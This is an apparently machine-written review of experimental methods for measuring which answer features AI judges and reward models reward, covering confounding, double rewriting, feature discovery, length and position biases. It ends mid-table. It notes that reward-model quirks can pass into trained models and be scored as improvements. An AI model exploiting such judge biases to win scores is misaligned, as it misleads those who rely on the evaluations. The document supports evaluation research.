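# Using psychophysics and conjoint experiments to measure what AI judges and reward models reward

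## AI judges, reward models and three borrowed experimental traditions

An AI judge is a language model prompted to score an answer or to choose between answers. Developers train a reward model on records of which answers people preferred, and it gives any answer a single number. Both now do grading that people used to do, and developers use the results to train and rank other language models. Neither comes with a description of what it rewards, so a high score might be due to an answer's correctness, its length, or its bold text and cheerful opening.

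Psychologists and market researchers have the same difficulty with people, whose choices are easier to observe than their reasons. So they deliberately vary the options, record the choices and infer what drove them. These designs also apply to machine judges, though imperfectly.

In this report, a feature is a property of an answer that an experimenter can vary, such as length, list formatting, flattery or a factual error. A level is one of the values that a feature takes in an experiment. For example, length might have the levels 100 words and 300 words, and a factual error might have the levels present and absent. The older literatures use "factor" or "attribute" instead of "feature".

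### What goes in and what comes out

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a real number. An AI judge takes the same material plus written instructions and returns text that contains a verdict. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) lists the main uses of reward models: training a language model after its initial training, picking the best of several sampled answers, and evaluation.

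Reward models also label training data. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) used about 60,000 prompts with five answers each. For each prompt, the answer with the highest reward-model score was marked as preferred and the one with the lowest as dispreferred, and two language models were trained on the pairs. AI judges then graded the trained models. On one benchmark, gpt-4-turbo, from 2023, chose between each new answer and one of its own. On another, gpt-4o, from 2024, rated answers from 1 to 10. A quirk in the reward model can pass into the trained model through these labels, and an AI judge with the same quirk would count it as an improvement.

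Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which turns two scores into a probability:

P(answer 1 preferred) = sigmoid(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two scores, and training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the human choices. The probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one point gives 73% and a gap of three gives 95%.

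Shinoda and colleagues print two answers to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn. The first is long, with several paragraphs, bold text and a made-up "autumn hormone". The second is short and correct. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, an open reward model from 2024, scored the false answer −3.0312 and the correct one −3.0468. The gap is 0.0156, so the formula gives the false answer a 50.4% probability of being preferred. That is practically a tie, but a labelling procedure that looks only at which score is higher would record a win for the false answer. We also can't tell from this pair what caused the gap, because the answers differ in length, layout, tone and truth.

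### Why comparing averages misleads

The obvious remedy is to collect many answers and compare the average scores of those with the feature and those without. An invented example has 200 answers and a reward model that gives two points to an accurate answer and none to an inaccurate one, regardless of length.

| Invented data | Accurate | Inaccurate | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 long answers | 80 | 20 | 1.6 |
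| 100 short answers | 40 | 60 | 0.8 |

Long answers score 0.8 points higher on average, so an analyst who had only the averages would report a bias towards length where none exists. This is confounding, in which the effect of one feature gets mixed up with the effect of another that occurs alongside it. Confounding can also hide a real bias. If the same model took 0.8 points off every long answer, the two averages would match and the analyst would miss the penalty.

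An analyst who had labelled every answer for accuracy could compare long and short answers among the accurate ones only, and would find no difference. But this method only controls for confounders that somebody thought to label, and there is no obvious end to the list of things that go with length, such as examples, caveats, structure and a more capable author. Random assignment also deals with the unlabelled ones. The experimenter has a long and a short version of every answer and tosses a coin to decide which one the judge scores. Because the toss doesn't depend on accuracy, about 60% of the answers in each group will be accurate, provided the two versions of each answer are equally accurate. Both averages will then be near 1.2, and the false bias will disappear.

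If R is the score and W is 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, the comparison of averages estimates E[R | W = 1] − E[R | W = 0]. The quantity of interest is E[R(1) − R(0)], where R(1) and R(0) are the scores the same answer would get with and without the feature. These two quantities can differ by any amount, however large the dataset.

Reber and colleagues tested this on a real reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, using a feature that ought not to matter, namely whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typing errors only to the reviews that did. When they compared average scores, an opening vowel appeared to lower the score, and this apparent effect grew as they added more errors. One review that began "It wsa great to see smoe" scored −7.6. Corrected versions scored −5.6 whether they opened with "It" or "Great", so the typing errors accounted for the whole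 two-point difference.

Reber and colleagues then compared plain averages with estimates from rewritten answers on several leading reward models of the time. The averages gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They suggest that the well-known length bias of reward models may be mostly an artefact of careless comparison. Anyone who doubts the quality of the rewrites would naturally be more cautious, since the corrected estimates depend on it.

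Benchmarks can mislead in the same way. Shinoda and colleagues report that FsfairX picked the better answer in 95% of test pairs where that answer was longer, and in 78% where it was shorter. The gap may well reflect a bias toward longer answers. But the lengths were not randomly assigned, so the pairs where the shorter answer was better may simply be harder.

### Crops, sensations and purchases

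Factorial experiments began in agriculture. The statistician Ronald Fisher joined Rothamsted, an English agricultural research station, in 1919. Its director, Sir John Russell, advised in 1926 that experimenters should ask only one question at a time. Fisher argued the opposite the same year, as *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"* (Speed, 1990) recounts. In a factorial trial, the plots receive every combination of, say, potato variety and manure, so one harvest shows the effect of each and whether manure helps one variety more than another. In a later note on *The arrangement of field experiments* (Fisher, 1926), Fisher gave his two aims as greater precision and a valid estimate of error. Random assignment served the second. Researchers in psychology and education later used these methods to study which conditions change people's responses and whether the effect of one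 condition depends on another. Speed adds the criticism that the error within a single trial was often far smaller than the variation between years and between places. Likewise, a very precise estimate of what an AI judge rewards on one set of prompts may not hold on the next set.

Psychophysics is older. Liang and Acuna (2019), in *Artificial mental phenomena*, date it to a book that Gustav Fechner published in 1860. Its question is how a physical quantity, such as weight or brightness, relates to what a person perceives. Nobody can observe the sensation directly, so the experimenter asks which of two weights is heavier, many times over, and counts the replies. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone extended the method to things with no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the fact that people contradict themselves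 when they judge the same pair twice. Each look at a specimen, on this account, produces an impression that fluctuates around a typical value, and the observer chooses whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at that moment. The law reads:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two specimens on the psychological scale, σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads of their impressions, and r is the correlation between the fluctuations. The term x₁₂ converts the share of choices for specimen 1 into a distance on the normal curve. If the spreads are equal and the correlation is zero, the right-hand side simplifies to 1.414 x₁₂, measured in units of the spread. Suppose an observer prefers one specimen in 75% of trials. Then x₁₂ is 0.674, and the specimens lie 0.95 units apart. The Bradley–Terry model has the same form but uses a slightly different curve, which converts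 75% into a gap of 1.10 points. A reward model's score is therefore closely related to Thurstone's scale. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone thought the law's main characteristic was perhaps its complete independence of physical measurement. This independence allows the law to apply to flattery as well as to weights.

Conjoint analysis came from mathematical psychology by way of marketing. Length can be measured by laying rods end to end, but preferences can't be combined this way. In 1964, R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey published a way to measure such quantities. Luce (1965) explains that the method needs no joining operation and relies on the trade-off between two components, meaning how much of one makes up for a loss of the other. According to *A short history of conjoint analysis*, published by Quirk's, the marketing professor Paul Green saw a use for it just before 1970 and brought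 it to market research with Vithala Rao in 1971. Market researchers used it to study what buyers will give up, in price or quality, to get more of something else. *Your Reviews Replicate You* (Xuan, Hwang and Lee, 2026) describes how respondents at first rated whole product descriptions and, in later versions, chose between them. The analyst uses these ratings or choices to estimate part-worths, which are the contributions of each feature level to the appeal of the whole. For an AI judge, the equivalent question is how large a factual error a friendlier tone can offset.

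The traditions were never sealed off from one another. Green (1973) names both experimental design and psychophysics among the sources of conjoint measurement.

### When the respondent is a machine

Researchers tried psychophysics on AI systems before language models became common judges. At DeepMind, Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2018) built *Psychlab*, a simulated laboratory in which an artificial agent stands before a virtual screen and responds by looking at targets. They tested UNREAL, an agent that learns from rewards, on classic tasks such as finding the gap in a ring, and made the trials harder or easier according to its results. UNREAL had worse visual acuity than people at the same screen resolution, and it learned faster about large targets than about small ones. These results prompted the team to add a simple model of the fovea, the sharp centre of the eye's visual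 field, which also improved the agent's play in laser-tag games outside the laboratory. Most bias studies have not led to a repair like this. The method was laborious because UNREAL did not understand language, so the researchers had to teach it each task through rewards, much as one trains a monkey.

Liang and Acuna applied forced choice directly to word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, instead of using a simulated room. They blended a female word with a male word in varying proportions, combined the blend with an occupation, and used a simple scoring rule to choose "female" or "male". For "electrician", the answer switched to male before the blend was half male, which they read as a bias. Across occupations, the switching points in their GloVe embeddings, trained on Wikipedia text from March 2019, correlated with the real share of men at only 0.37, whereas an earlier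 association test had reached 0.9.

There is a further difficulty, visible in their own scoring rule. Write a for the similarity between the occupation and the female word, b for its similarity to the male word, and s for the similarity between the two gendered words. Setting the two scores equal and solving for the male share of the blend gives

switching point = ½ + (a − b) / (2(1 − s))

So the switching point is a rescaled difference between two similarities that can be computed from the embeddings without an experiment. A forced-choice experiment is worth running when no such formula is available, as is the case when the judge is a large language model.

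Such a judge is in some ways an ideal subject. Xuan and colleagues note that people are expensive to recruit for conjoint studies, and that as the questions go on they lose attention or fall back on simple rules. (They propose using language models to stand in for customers, but they are still studying the customers' preferences, not the model's.) Machine trials cost very little. Reber and colleagues paid roughly $60 to have gpt-4o-2024-08-06 rewrite 25,000 film reviews and then rewrite the rewrites. The experimenter can also start each trial in a fresh session, so that earlier verdicts don't affect later ones. Thurstone wrote in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* that the law of comparative judgment applies ideally when one observer judges every pair several hundred times. Few people would be willing to judge essays that many times, but a model can do it in an afternoon.

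The benefit of this repetition is less clear. A reward model normally returns the same score for the same text, so scoring a pair repeatedly adds no information, and the scores lack the fluctuation that Thurstone used as a unit of measurement. Liang and Acuna had this problem with their embeddings, so they trained 32 versions on resampled text to get some variation. With a fixed judge, the variation has to come mainly from new questions and answers, which take more work than repeating the same calls.

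The hardest difference is that an answer's length can't be changed on its own. A psychologist can make a grey paper darker without changing its size, but making an answer 200 words longer means adding content, such as an example, a caveat or a second mistake, and that content is a feature too. Randomly assigning which version the judge reads doesn't control for what else changed when someone wrote the longer one.

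## Choosing features and writing versions of an answer that differ in one of them

The experimenter first chooses which features to vary, then writes counterfactual pairs. A counterfactual pair is two versions of an answer meant to differ in only one feature. Few pairs differ in only that feature, so the experimenter also needs a way to detect or cancel any other differences.

### Where candidate features come from

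Many studies start with biases that earlier work has reported. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes seven from the literature on AI judges: the claimed author of an answer, its length, other reviewers' opinion of it, citations, tone, a claim that somebody has revised it, and the author's social group. Such a list takes no work to draw up and makes results easy to compare, but it can't include a preference that nobody has thought of. Several groups have therefore tried to find features automatically.

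In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) took 27,734 pairs of answers, subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder is a small neural network that must rebuild its input from a few active units (here 4 out of 32), which tends to make each unit stand for one recognisable contrast. GPT-5.1 proposed a description of each unit based on the five pairs that activated it most strongly. GPT-5-mini then read 100 other pairs and picked the answer in each that fitted the description better. Eighteen of the 32 descriptions passed this test, compared with only four from principal component analysis, an older way of summarising such differences.

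One of the 18 features contrasts concrete structures and measurable processes with flexibility and uncertainty. Three judges from 2025 (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) all tended to prefer the concrete answer after a regression controlled for the other features. Few people would have listed this feature by hand. But the 32 units predicted GPT-5.1's choices with a score of only 0.61, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A network trained directly on the judges' choices reached 0.81, though at most six of the 32 features extracted from it had a description that passed. So the readable features miss much of what drives the judges' choices.

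A judge's written justifications are another place to look. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, asked a language model to compare many pairs of texts, name the features on which they differed, and say which text had more of each. A second call grouped the phrases into shared features. They then fitted a two-part model. If Δ is the gap between the two texts on some feature,

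P(feature cited) = sigmoid(log(2 cosh Δ) + γ)

P(first text named as stronger, if cited) = sigmoid(Δ + β)

γ is how readily the judge cites that feature in general, and β is its bias towards the text shown first. The first formula rises with the size of the gap in either direction, so when the judge doesn't cite a feature, that counts as evidence that the texts hardly differ on it. With an invented γ of −3, the predicted chance of a citation is 9% for pairs that don't differ on the feature and 27% for pairs with a gap of 2.

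Arnaudo and colleagues tested this method on 200 synthetic cover letters in which they had planted 16 features. It recovered all 16, while a language model that read the whole set at once missed some and merged others. This is good evidence that the method finds real differences between texts, but it doesn't show that a judge's verdicts depend on the features it cites, since a judge could cite clear structure and still choose by length.

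In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) looked for shortcuts in the data itself. They had a language model propose surface patterns as short computer expressions, each true or false of any text, and kept the patterns that were associated with a particular label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part. In the safety questions of RewardBench2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers, an apologetic refusal predicted the label every time. Markdown headers stood out in the factuality questions, and none of the 95 candidate patterns survived in the questions about following precise instructions. Ravuru and Srivastava didn't run a reward model on these patterns, so the findings describe the benchmark's labels and don't show whether any reward model relies on headers.

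### Why a discovered feature is only a hypothesis

For ordinary text classifiers, Ravuru and Srivastava did test the patterns they found. In one task, a classifier had to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers had GPT-4o edit a pattern out of each example while preserving the relation between the sentences, then measured how far the classifier's probability for the label associated with that pattern fell. BERT (a language model from 2018) depended on nine of ten patterns and RoBERTa (from 2019) on six. Neither relied on the pattern that paired "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although it multiplied the odds of its label by ten in the data.

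The result was starker for film reviews. Ravuru and Srivastava tested 13 word patterns in two collections of reviews, where the patterns raised the odds of their labels about fivefold on average. Removing them left BERT's predictions almost unchanged. If an edit replaces "superb" with other praise, the review is still positive, so a classifier that responds to praise in general should still label it positive.

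Explanations of reward-model scores do little better. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-4o pairs of answers with different scores and asked which behaviours explained the gap. They then added each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, removed it from the higher-scoring one, and scored both again. The share of proposed explanations that moved the score the right way in both tests was 35.6% for FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 (2024), 35.0% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B (2025) and 38.1% for RM-Mistral-7B (2024). If any movement in the right direction counts as a pass, random score changes would pass both tests about a quarter of the time. The researchers also used the test results to train smaller models as explainers, and the best of these reached 48.4% on FsfairX.

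### Inserting a string or rewriting the answer

The cleanest way to make a pair is to attach a fixed string to an answer without changing the answer itself. Xu and colleagues did this for four of their seven features, for example by putting "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" in front of an answer or adding a line after it about what reviewers had thought. Because the answer is identical in both versions, it can't explain a change in score.

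Knowing that only the added line changed helps when a result is surprising. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from 2024, gave the plain answers an average of 5.84 out of 10. A line saying that most reviewers found the answer unhelpful lowered the average to 4.28. A line saying that most reviewers found it helpful also lowered it, to 5.38. If the answers had been rewritten, the rewriting might have made them worse. Here the added line must have caused the drop, though the experiment doesn't explain why praise would lower the score.

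However, strings suit only features that can be added to an answer without changing the rest of it, such as a claimed author, an endorsement or a flattering opening sentence. Each estimate also applies to only one wording in one position, so a study of flattery should use several flattering sentences and compare them with neutral sentences of the same length. A string may also give the judge real information. If it truthfully reports that reviewers found an answer unhelpful, a judge that can't check the answer has some reason to lower its score.

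Tone, complexity and length are properties of the whole text, so researchers usually vary them by asking a language model to rewrite it. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) consider it intractable to produce ideal counterfactuals, which would differ from the original text only in the intended attribute. They use rewrites as approximations and accept that other attributes may change too.

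Some of the rewrites printed by Reber and colleagues show how large the unintended changes can be. They told gpt-4o-2024-08-06 to change an answer's sentiment and nothing else. One original answer asked the user to clarify what "task rabbit" meant. The positive rewrite began with "Certainly!" and explained that Task Rabbit is a service for people who need help with tasks. ArmoRM, an open reward model from 2024, scored the original 0.077 and the rewrite 0.108. The rewrite gave an answer instead of asking for clarification, and that change alone might account for the higher score.

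### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues' method, RATE, uses such rewrites while allowing for their imperfections. It estimates the quantity introduced earlier, E[R(1) − R(0)], known as the average treatment effect. They also estimate this effect separately for answers that originally had the feature and for answers that lacked it. The two effects can differ, because making a helpful answer unhelpful may lower the reward more than making an unhelpful one helpful raises it.

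Write Re(y, 1) for a rewrite of answer y that has the feature, and Re(y, 0) for a rewrite that lacks it. The single-rewrite estimator compares each original with its rewrite:

- if y has the feature: R(y) − R(Re(y, 0))
- if y lacks the feature: R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y)

In both comparisons, the rewriter has edited only one of the two texts. Suppose the feature adds τ points to the score and the rewriter's general tidying adds q points. The estimated effect of the feature is then τ + q for answers that start without it and τ − q for answers that start with it. These errors cancel in the overall average only if the two groups of answers are the same size and benefit equally from tidying.

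Tidying also affects He and colleagues' pair of tests. It raises the score by q whether the rewriter adds a behaviour or removes it, so an explanation passes both tests only if the behaviour's own effect on the score is larger than q. Some of the explanations that failed may therefore be true but describe behaviours with small effects.

RATE rewrites each rewrite back to the original level of the feature and drops the original text from the comparison:

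- if y has the feature: R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))
- if y lacks the feature: R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

Both texts have now been through the rewriter, so q cancels out of the difference. The final estimate is the average difference over all answers. In the Task Rabbit case, the second rewrite made the explanation negative again but did not restore the original question, and ArmoRM scored this version 0.094. The estimated effect of positive sentiment is 0.031 with a single rewrite and 0.014 with a double rewrite.

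The same thing happens with length. Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from an internet forum, with ArmoRM's score for each version. Averaged over the eight, the effect of greater length is 0.019 with single rewrites and 0.002 with double rewrites. Eight answers are too few to estimate anything, but they do show where the difference comes from. GPT-4o tidied a roughly typed list of the advantages of "ssd's" when lengthening it, and the list stayed tidy when GPT-4o shortened it again.

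### Two assumptions and how they fail

RATE depends on two assumptions. The first concerns the rewriter: its unintended changes must come from the same distribution whichever way it is moving the feature. It may correct typing errors every time, or half the time at random, but it must not correct them more often when making a text positive than when making it negative. The second concerns the reward model, whose score must split into two parts that add together:

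R = R₁(feature, properties the rewriter leaves alone) + R₂(properties the rewriter may change)

Topic would typically belong in the first part and grammar in the second. Subtracting one rewritten text's reward from the other's leaves the feature's effect plus the difference between two values of R₂. Under the first assumption, these two values have the same average, so the estimate is correct on average. Halving its error takes four times as many answers. Reber and colleagues present the conditions as sufficient, and they meant the theorem only to show that imperfect rewrites can give a correct estimate.

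The table gives invented scores for three answers that originally lack the feature. In the first and third rows, the original contains typing errors that lower its score by two points.

| Invented case | Original | Rewrite with the feature | Rewritten back | Single-rewrite estimate | RATE estimate | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly tone is worth 0.5, and every rewrite corrects the errors | 3.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
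| Extra words are worth 0.2, but lengthening also adds an example worth 1 and shortening removes it | 5.0 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Friendly tone is worth 2 in error-free text and nothing elsewhere, and every rewrite corrects the errors | 3.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

RATE works in the first row. In the second, the side effect depends on the direction of the rewrite. Only the long versions have the example, so a second rewrite can't cancel the effect. It would be wrong to report that the reward model gives 1.2 points for extra words, even if examples count as part of what makes an answer longer. On that view, 1.2 correctly describes what happens when this rewriter lengthens this answer. Reber and colleagues say that the wording of the instruction determines which attribute the rewriter changes.

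In the third row, the effects of tone and errors are not additive. The rewriter behaves consistently, but it also corrects the errors, and tone matters only in text without errors. RATE therefore gives the effect of tone in tidy text, although the original was untidy. That may be a minor problem for a reward model that will mostly score fluent machine-written answers, and a serious one if people write the answers.

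### How RATE performed

Reber and colleagues tested whether FsfairX rewards reviews that open with a vowel, which should not affect the score. As they added typing errors, the single-rewrite estimate fell along with the plain averages. When GPT-4o rewrote a review to remove its opening vowel, it also corrected the errors without being asked, and FsfairX scored the rewrite higher. The RATE estimate stayed near zero throughout.

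For a second test they used a DistilBERT sentiment classifier as a stand-in for a reward model, since it also reads a text and returns a number. That number shouldn't depend on length. They assembled 11 sets of about 9,000 film reviews, ranging from one with no association between length and sentiment to one in which every long review was positive and every short one negative. The plain averages followed the association closely. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, though the single-rewrite estimate became steadily more negative while RATE's did not change.

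They also estimated the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores while increasing the share of helpful answers that were complex. Nobody knows the true effect, but it shouldn't change when only the mix of answers does. The estimates based on plain averages rose, while RATE's stayed close to constant.

These are fair tests of how RATE handles the problem it was built for, a misleading association in the dataset. They are much weaker tests of the first assumption, because none of them uses a reward model that gives points for whatever a rewriter adds when it lengthens an answer, as in the second row of the table.

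The best-known result is that the measured length effect of real reward models shrank when RATE replaced the plain averages. Confounding is a likely explanation, but a smaller difference in length might also contribute. Reber and colleagues used only two levels of length, longer and shorter, and didn't specify how much GPT-4o should add or cut. If long and short answers differ by 300 words in the original data but by 80 in the rewritten versions, we would expect a smaller effect even without confounding. A report should therefore give the length difference in words next to the estimate.

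The company NCSOFT built Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, a 2024 reward model, to correct several suspected biases in FsfairX, including length. RATE suggests that the improvement on length was smaller than the plain averages implied, and that the new model may penalise complexity as a side effect.

### Padding and truncation measure different things

An experimenter can vary an answer's length by padding a short answer or cutting a long one. Soumik (2026) did both in *Judging the Judges*. For 50 pairs, Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash elaborate on a short answer without adding facts, which raised the average length from 64 words to 178. For another 25 pairs, Soumik mechanically cut full answers averaging 485 words at a sentence boundary, leaving about 40% of the text.

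Five judges compared the versions between April and June 2025. The padding score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so zero means no preference.

| Judge | Padding score | Chose the complete answer over the truncated one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
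| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

The truncation pairs alone suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 strongly favours longer answers, while the padding pairs suggest that it is indifferent or slightly prefers shorter ones. Both results can be right, because cutting an answer removes information and padding is meant to add none. A truncated answer also tends to lack its ending, which a judge might penalise separately.

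Soumik concludes that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o respond to quality, while the other three also reward length for its own sake. The contrast between the extremes looks reliable, but the small scores are weak evidence. With 50 pairs, the standard error of a padding score can be as large as 0.14, so a score of −0.12 is consistent with no preference. The scores also changed with the procedure, moving to +0.14 for Claude Sonnet 4 and +0.28 for GPT-4o when the prompt required step-by-step reasoning and a scoring rubric and Soumik combined the verdicts from both orders of presentation.

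In 16 of the 50 pairs, the answer that was meant to be expanded was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and counted the longer answer in each as the long one. This gets the lengths right but mixes two comparisons, because in those 16 pairs the longer answer is the unpadded original. The paper's list of main results still includes the claim that every judge prefers concise answers. That claim is left over from an analysis that did not use actual length, and the corrected scores contradict it for three of the five judges.

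### Checking the pairs before trusting the scores

Checking word counts would have caught those 16 pairs before they went to any judge. This is a manipulation check, a test of whether the experimenter changed what they intended to. Ravuru and Srivastava automated it by running each pattern's expression on the edited text and sending the edit back with feedback if the pattern was still there. No simple expression can detect features such as tone, but a reader or a second model can judge which version is friendlier without knowing which one was meant to be.

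The chosen feature doesn't make sense in every answer. When GPT-4o was asked to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, it wrote about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size". It also sometimes answered a question it was supposed to rewrite, until Reber and colleagues added an instruction forbidding this. They read samples of the rewrites and used only datasets in which the feature made sense throughout. Researchers who discard individual pairs should fix their rule before looking at the scores, or they may discard pairs because the scores don't fit the result they expect.

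The next step is to check that quality stayed the same. Xu and colleagues had graduate students compare 250 original answers with padded versions, and another 250 with versions in a different tone. The students rated facts, logic, completeness and overall quality from 1 to 5, where 3 meant equal, and the averages ran from 2.94 to 3.02. Xu and colleagues then used an equivalence test, which passes only if the data rule out a difference larger than a margin chosen in advance, here 0.30 points. They needed this test because a small or noisy sample fails to detect most differences, so finding none doesn't show that quality is equal. All eight comparisons passed, but averages can hide individual failures, and 6.3% of the ratings marked the padded version as worse overall. They ran the same check on four of the features that leave the original wording intact, and the students' ratings hardly changed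 there either.

A few bad pairs can matter when the effect is small. In Ravuru and Srivastava's audit, 94 of 100 accepted edits preserved the correct label. If each of the other six moved the classifier's probability by 50 percentage points in the same direction, the average over all 100 would shift by three points, the smallest effect they would count.

In a round trip, the experimenter rewrites each answer to the opposite level and back again, then compares its score with the original's. This can reveal changes that nobody thought to look for. When Reber and colleagues did this for sentiment with ArmoRM, the scores shifted, so the rewriter must have altered something besides sentiment that ArmoRM responds to. But a round trip misses side effects that the second rewrite undoes. In the second row of the invented table, the second rewrite removes the added example and the score returns to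 exactly 5.0.

The experimenter can find that kind of error by comparing the rewritten versions with each other and counting their examples, factual claims, caveats and list items. Ravuru and Srivastava had a related problem with features that occur together. Their edits usually removed all of them at once, so they could credit one feature with the effect of another. On a dataset of toxic comments, BERT appeared to rely on all ten patterns, but on only nine when they removed one pattern at a time and kept the rest. If the long versions of an answer tend to have more examples than the short ones, the experimenter can tell the rewriter to keep the number of examples fixed, or can vary that number as a separate feature.

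## Recording the judge's verdicts: order, rating scales and repeated runs

Once the counterfactual pairs are ready, the experimenter decides what the judge should return for each one. A reward model can return only a number, but an AI judge can score the responses or choose between them, with or without the option of a tie. Some judges also expose the probabilities behind their verdicts, though every format loses some information.

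| Verdict | What it loses |
|---|---|
| Score, such as 1 to 10 | Differences smaller than one step, and any rise above the top score |
| Choice between two answers | The size of the preference in a single trial |
| Choice with ties allowed | Slight preferences that the judge reports as ties |
| Token probabilities | Little, but not every provider exposes them |
| Reward | A common unit, so half a point may be a lot for one reward model and little for another |

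### Coarse scales, ceilings and missing verdicts

Before a language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word), it computes a probability for every possible token. Suppose a judge gives a plain answer an 8 with 60% probability and a 7 with 40%, and gives the bulleted version an 8 with 80% probability and a 7 with 20%. The most likely score is 8 both times, so an experimenter who records only that score will find no effect. The probability-weighted averages are 7.6 and 7.8, a difference of 0.2.

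*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the most likely score with the weighted average on pairs where people had marked the better answer. When the most likely score on a nine-point scale was used, GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) gave both answers the same score in 17% of pairs. The weighted averages favoured the better answer in 72% of those ties. On a 99-point scale, GPT-4o tied 20% of the pairs. Asking for written reasoning before the score also hid small differences. It cut the spread of GPT-4o's probabilities from about 10% of the scale to 4%, because by the end of the reasoning most of the probability was on one number. An experimenter studying a judge that normally reasons first should still let it do so, since the aim is to measure the judge as people use it.

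A score near the top of the scale has little room to rise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini (2024) and GPT-4.1-mini (2025) score two good answers to each of 29 questions, and the averages were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. On such answers, the scale cannot record the full effect of a feature that would add a point, but it can record the full effect of one that subtracts a point. An experimenter might then wrongly conclude that errors lower the judge's scores but flattery does not raise them. It is safer to start from answers that score near the middle of the scale.

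Forced choices avoid the ceiling that scores can hit, but they produce a winner even when the judge barely distinguishes the answers. Yagubyan's judges regularly picked winners although their average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points. Yagubyan concludes that forced choices exaggerate differences, but the scores were close to 10 and may also have understated them. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3.1-70B's (2024) five-point scores conflicted with its choices in 23.3% of pairs, including pairs where it gave equal scores but chose a winner. Using a finer scale and token probabilities lowered this to 14.9%, so the coarse format caused at least part of the conflict.

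Allowing ties is of limited help because judges declare them far less often than people do. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) found this with *PRIMEAPE*, a set of 2,205 answer pairs in seven languages. Some replies also contain no usable verdict. Their twelve judges gave a valid verdict 90.5% of the time on average, and Phi-4-mini (2025) did so only 62.7% of the time. If a judge fails more often on long answers, dropping the failures leaves different questions in the long and short groups. The experimenter should count missing verdicts separately for each version, and drop both versions of a pair if either verdict is missing.

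### Presentation order

When comparing two answers, many judges favour the one that comes first, and researchers studying style can mistake this for an effect of style. The table shows how often two invented judges choose the bulleted version of an answer over the plain one.

| Invented judge | Bulleted version always first | Plain version always first | Both orders averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores bullets, picks the first answer 70% of the time | 70% | 30% | 50% |
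| Ignores order, picks the bulleted answer 70% of the time | 70% | 70% | 70% |

An experimenter who always puts the bulleted version first can't tell a judge that prefers bullets from one that prefers the first answer. Counterbalancing solves this by showing every pair in both orders. Let d be the judge's preference for the feature and b its bias towards the first answer, both in log-odds. The log-odds of choosing the version with the feature are d + b when it comes first and d − b when it comes second, and their average is d. Choosing the order of each pair at random gives the same result on average with half as many calls, but leaves more noise.

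Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, compared a plain answer with the same answer with a bullet in front, always showing the two versions in the same order. On the English items, Gemini 3.5 Flash (2026) never chose the bulleted version and GLM-5.2 (2026) chose it 88% of the time. Ballı treats these results as formatting preferences, which they may be, but a judge that always picked the same position would also choose the bulleted version 0% or 100% of the time. Ballı tested for order effects separately, but on pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, where correctness gives a judge a better reason to choose than position does.

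Yagubyan's results on order are also hard to interpret. Over 50 trials per question, GPT-4o-mini chose answer A in most trials on 21 of 29 questions. A split at least this uneven would happen about 2.4% of the time if neither answer had an advantage. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which is consistent with no preference. Yagubyan describes A as the answer shown first, but also acknowledges that GPT-4o-mini wrote every answer A and GPT-4o every answer B, so GPT-4o-mini may have favoured its own writing. Yagubyan also reports randomising the order across trials. If A meant GPT-4o-mini's answer regardless of position, randomising would have cancelled any order effect, and the 21 majorities would reflect authorship or quality instead.

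The PRIMEAPE results are clearer because Mikhailov and colleagues had each judge compare the same answers in both orders. To calculate a position score, they assign +1 when the answer shown first wins, −1 when the one shown second wins and 0 for a tie, then average over both orders.

| Judge (year of release) | Position score | First answer won in both orders | Verdict survived the swap |
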